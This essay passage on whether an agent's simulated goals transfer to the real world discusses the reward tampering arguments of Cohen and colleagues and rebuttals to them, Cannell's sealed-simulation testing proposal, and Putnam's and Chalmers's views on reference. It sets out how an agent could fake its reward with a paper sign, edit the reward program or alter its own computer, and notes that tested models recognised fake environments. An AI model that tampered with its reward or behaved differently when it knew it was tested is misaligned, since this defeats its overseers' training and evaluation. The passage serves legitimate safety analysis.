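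Understanding human language also protects an agent against many visual mistakes, but only if its goal depends on that understanding. SIMA 2 could identify the house that was the colour of a ripe tomato, and it could probably distinguish a lemon from a ball. But the robot arms that put soup in the basket when told to fetch butter were also built on language models.

### The computer on the desk

The robot could also go to the computer because the yellow sphere it knew was an entry in a program's memory, rather than because of the picture. An agent that can use a keyboard or a network connection could change that entry. It might also take over the program that calculates the reward.

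Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent might well come to pursue the reward signal. In their main example, a box displays a number that measures how well things are going in the world, and a camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards as the number on the box (the *distant* reading) or as the number the camera captures (the *near* reading), and the two have always been the same.

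An agent could find out by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. A rough calculation shows why it would be tempted to try. Suppose it normally earns 0.6 per step and has 1,000 steps left, and that it gives the near reading a probability of $q$. If the near reading is right, the paper raises its reward by 0.4 at every step. If the distant reading is right, it wastes one step, worth at most 0.6. Trying is worthwhile if

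$$400\,q > 0.6\,(1-q)$$

which is true whenever $q$ is above about 0.15 per cent. The agent would then receive a 1, as the near reading predicts. Cohen and colleagues write that "no observation can refute" the idea that sending the reward was what satisfied the designers.

The same argument applies to an agent in a simulator. Inside the simulator, the sphere on the floor, the entry in the program's memory and the number the reward code returns always go together, and the agent has no way to separate them until it gets a network connection. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the reward function as an ordinary computer program, so an agent that seeks reward may have an incentive to change the program's code or its output. The paper compares this to experiments in which researchers put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains. Ngo,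 Chan and Mindermann also list fixation on the feedback process as one reason to expect unintended goals.

Turner objected in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that this misdescribes what reward does in most training. The training algorithm uses the reward to strengthen whatever computations came before it. The agent need not represent the reward or seek it. The XLand agent is an example, since it never receives its reward as an input.

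Much of the disagreement is about which agents the argument covers. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that plans ahead, forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from and tries to get more of it. They also assume it has no strong prior preference for the distant reading. The XLand agent doesn't fit this description, and neither does any frozen policy that has learned to pursue spheres directly. An agent that knows how people train AI systems could fit it better, because it could work out that a reward program exists without ever receiving a reward as input. Human text makes the lemon less likely and this outcome somewhat more likely.

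Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways of avoiding the problem, including imitation learning, risk aversion and *myopia*, making an agent care only about the immediate future. Richens and colleagues' exception suggests that myopia may make an agent less general. In the extreme case, an agent that looks only one step ahead need not learn how its world works, so it would probably not be a general agent.

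### Nothing in the room

Perhaps nothing in the playroom counts as a yellow sphere for the agent. It would then be like Arbital's agent that believed only in classical atoms, to which quarks could not matter. Some parts of the simulated world clearly have no counterpart in the playroom. For example, a player in XLand can make an opponent vanish for three seconds by tagging it, but nothing in the playroom can make a person vanish.

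One suggestion is to deliberately build an agent that can learn anything about the world but assigns value only in terms of its original concepts. Such an agent might have no reason to interfere with anything outside its simulator.

This is less reassuring than it seems, because a network outputs an action at every step whether or not its goal makes sense. The XLand agents had learned to try one thing after another and stop when they recognized success. A robot with this habit would keep rearranging the furniture if it recognized no state of the playroom as success. The SIMA Team had to include examples of doing nothing in SIMA 2's training so that it would stay still after finishing a task. An agent that cares only about the simulated sphere would also have a reason to protect the computer running the simulation, once it learned that the computer existed.

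### Finding out that the world was simulated

The agent might easily learn this from a person, a web page or the computer on the desk. People who doubt that a goal can survive the discovery point out that simulators leave out the agent's own mind. The player in XLand has a body in the landscape, but the network that controls it is elsewhere, and nothing that happens in the landscape can damage or change the network. Outside the simulator, the computer that runs the agent is part of the world the agent acts in, so the agent can find, copy or alter it. Training could not discourage the agent from altering itself, because the agent never had the opportunity to do so in the simulator.

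People provide some evidence that such a discovery need not be disastrous. Many generations believed their minds were separate from matter, and those who came to think otherwise mostly kept caring about the same things. But their brains could always be injured, whatever they believed.

In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), the AI researcher Jacob Cannell proposes raising agents in sealed simulations, in worlds without computers or texts from outside, so that they would not know they were being tested. Researchers could give them power over others in the simulated world, see how they used it, then improve the design and start again. This seems attractive because several language models in the previous section's tests noticed that their surroundings were fake, and their behaviour there became hard to interpret.

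Critics reply that a test inside the simulation leaves out the main danger of a real agent, which is that it can reach its own computer and the people who built it. A design that produces kind agents in a simulated village may depend on assumptions that hold only there. A capable enough agent might also realize that its world is simulated, after which its good behaviour would no longer show how it would behave elsewhere.

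Under Cannell's plan, researchers would take the design that worked in simulation and use it to train new agents in the real world. No agent would have to leave the simulation, and no goal would have to extend from a simulated sphere to a real ball. But the plan depends on the same design producing the same sort of goal in different surroundings. The game experiments give reason to doubt this, because the same network and training method produced agents that went for the cheese or for the corner, depending on which mazes they practised in.

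Training agents in sealed worlds would also take more resources than building on human writing. SIMA 2 and Tang and colleagues' model became useful quickly because they started with that writing, which a sealed simulation must keep out.

### What the agent's concepts refer to

The discussion so far has assumed that it is clear what the agent meant by "yellow sphere" in the simulator. Hilary Putnam considered a similar case in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), where he imagined brains that have always lived in a vat, connected to a computer that supplies all their experiences. Such a brain may think "there is a tree", but it has never had any contact with a tree. Putnam argued that its word "tree" must refer to something it does have contact with, such as the tree in the image or the part of the program that produces the image. He concluded that such a brain cannot truly think that it is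 in a vat, because its word "vat" does not refer to vats.

This is a form of *externalism*, the view that the meaning of a word depends partly on the speaker's surroundings and history. If Putnam is right, the XLand agent's concept of a yellow sphere refers to something in a computer program. The robot that walks past the ball and edits the program's memory would then be the one that stayed closest to its old goal.

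In his 2022 book *Reality+*, David Chalmers argues that virtual objects are real objects made of bits, which exist in computers and have effects. On this view, an agent raised in XLand was not deceived about spheres, and most of its beliefs about them were true. Chalmers also notes that only some words keep their meaning when applied to virtual things. A virtual calculator is a calculator, for example, but a virtual kitten is not a kitten. An agent whose goal is to win at chess could keep that goal unchanged outside the simulator, since chess is the same game on a screen and on a wooden board. A goal about spheres that can roll off a table would transfer less directly.

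What a word refers to can also change after a move. The name "Madagascar" once referred to part of the African mainland. The philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out that it came to refer to the island because Marco Polo misunderstood it. Other philosophers imagine a person who is unknowingly taken to a planet where the rivers contain a different liquid that looks and tastes like water. They argue that the traveller's word "water" still refers to the water at home at first, but refers to the local liquid after many years.

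By the same reasoning, the robot's concept would refer to simulated spheres on its first day in the playroom and to balls after it had handled balls for long enough. If it had spent that time collecting lemons instead, the concept might refer to lemons. Because what the concept refers to depends on what the agent does, the builders cannot use it to predict what the agent will do.

Agents that learned from human text are different because the people who wrote about trees had seen trees. So when SIMA 2 is told to find a tree, the word arguably refers to real trees by way of those writers. SIMA 2 would then be more like a person who plays video games than a brain that has always been in a vat.

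The philosophical arguments do show that an agent with simulated concepts is not simply confused, and that nothing inside the simulator makes the ball the one correct counterpart of the sphere. The ball is correct because the builders intended it to be. Which object the robot goes to depends on its network, so the builders have to test it, as with the warehouse robot. They could move the ball, hide the lemon or switch off the screen and watch where the robot goes.
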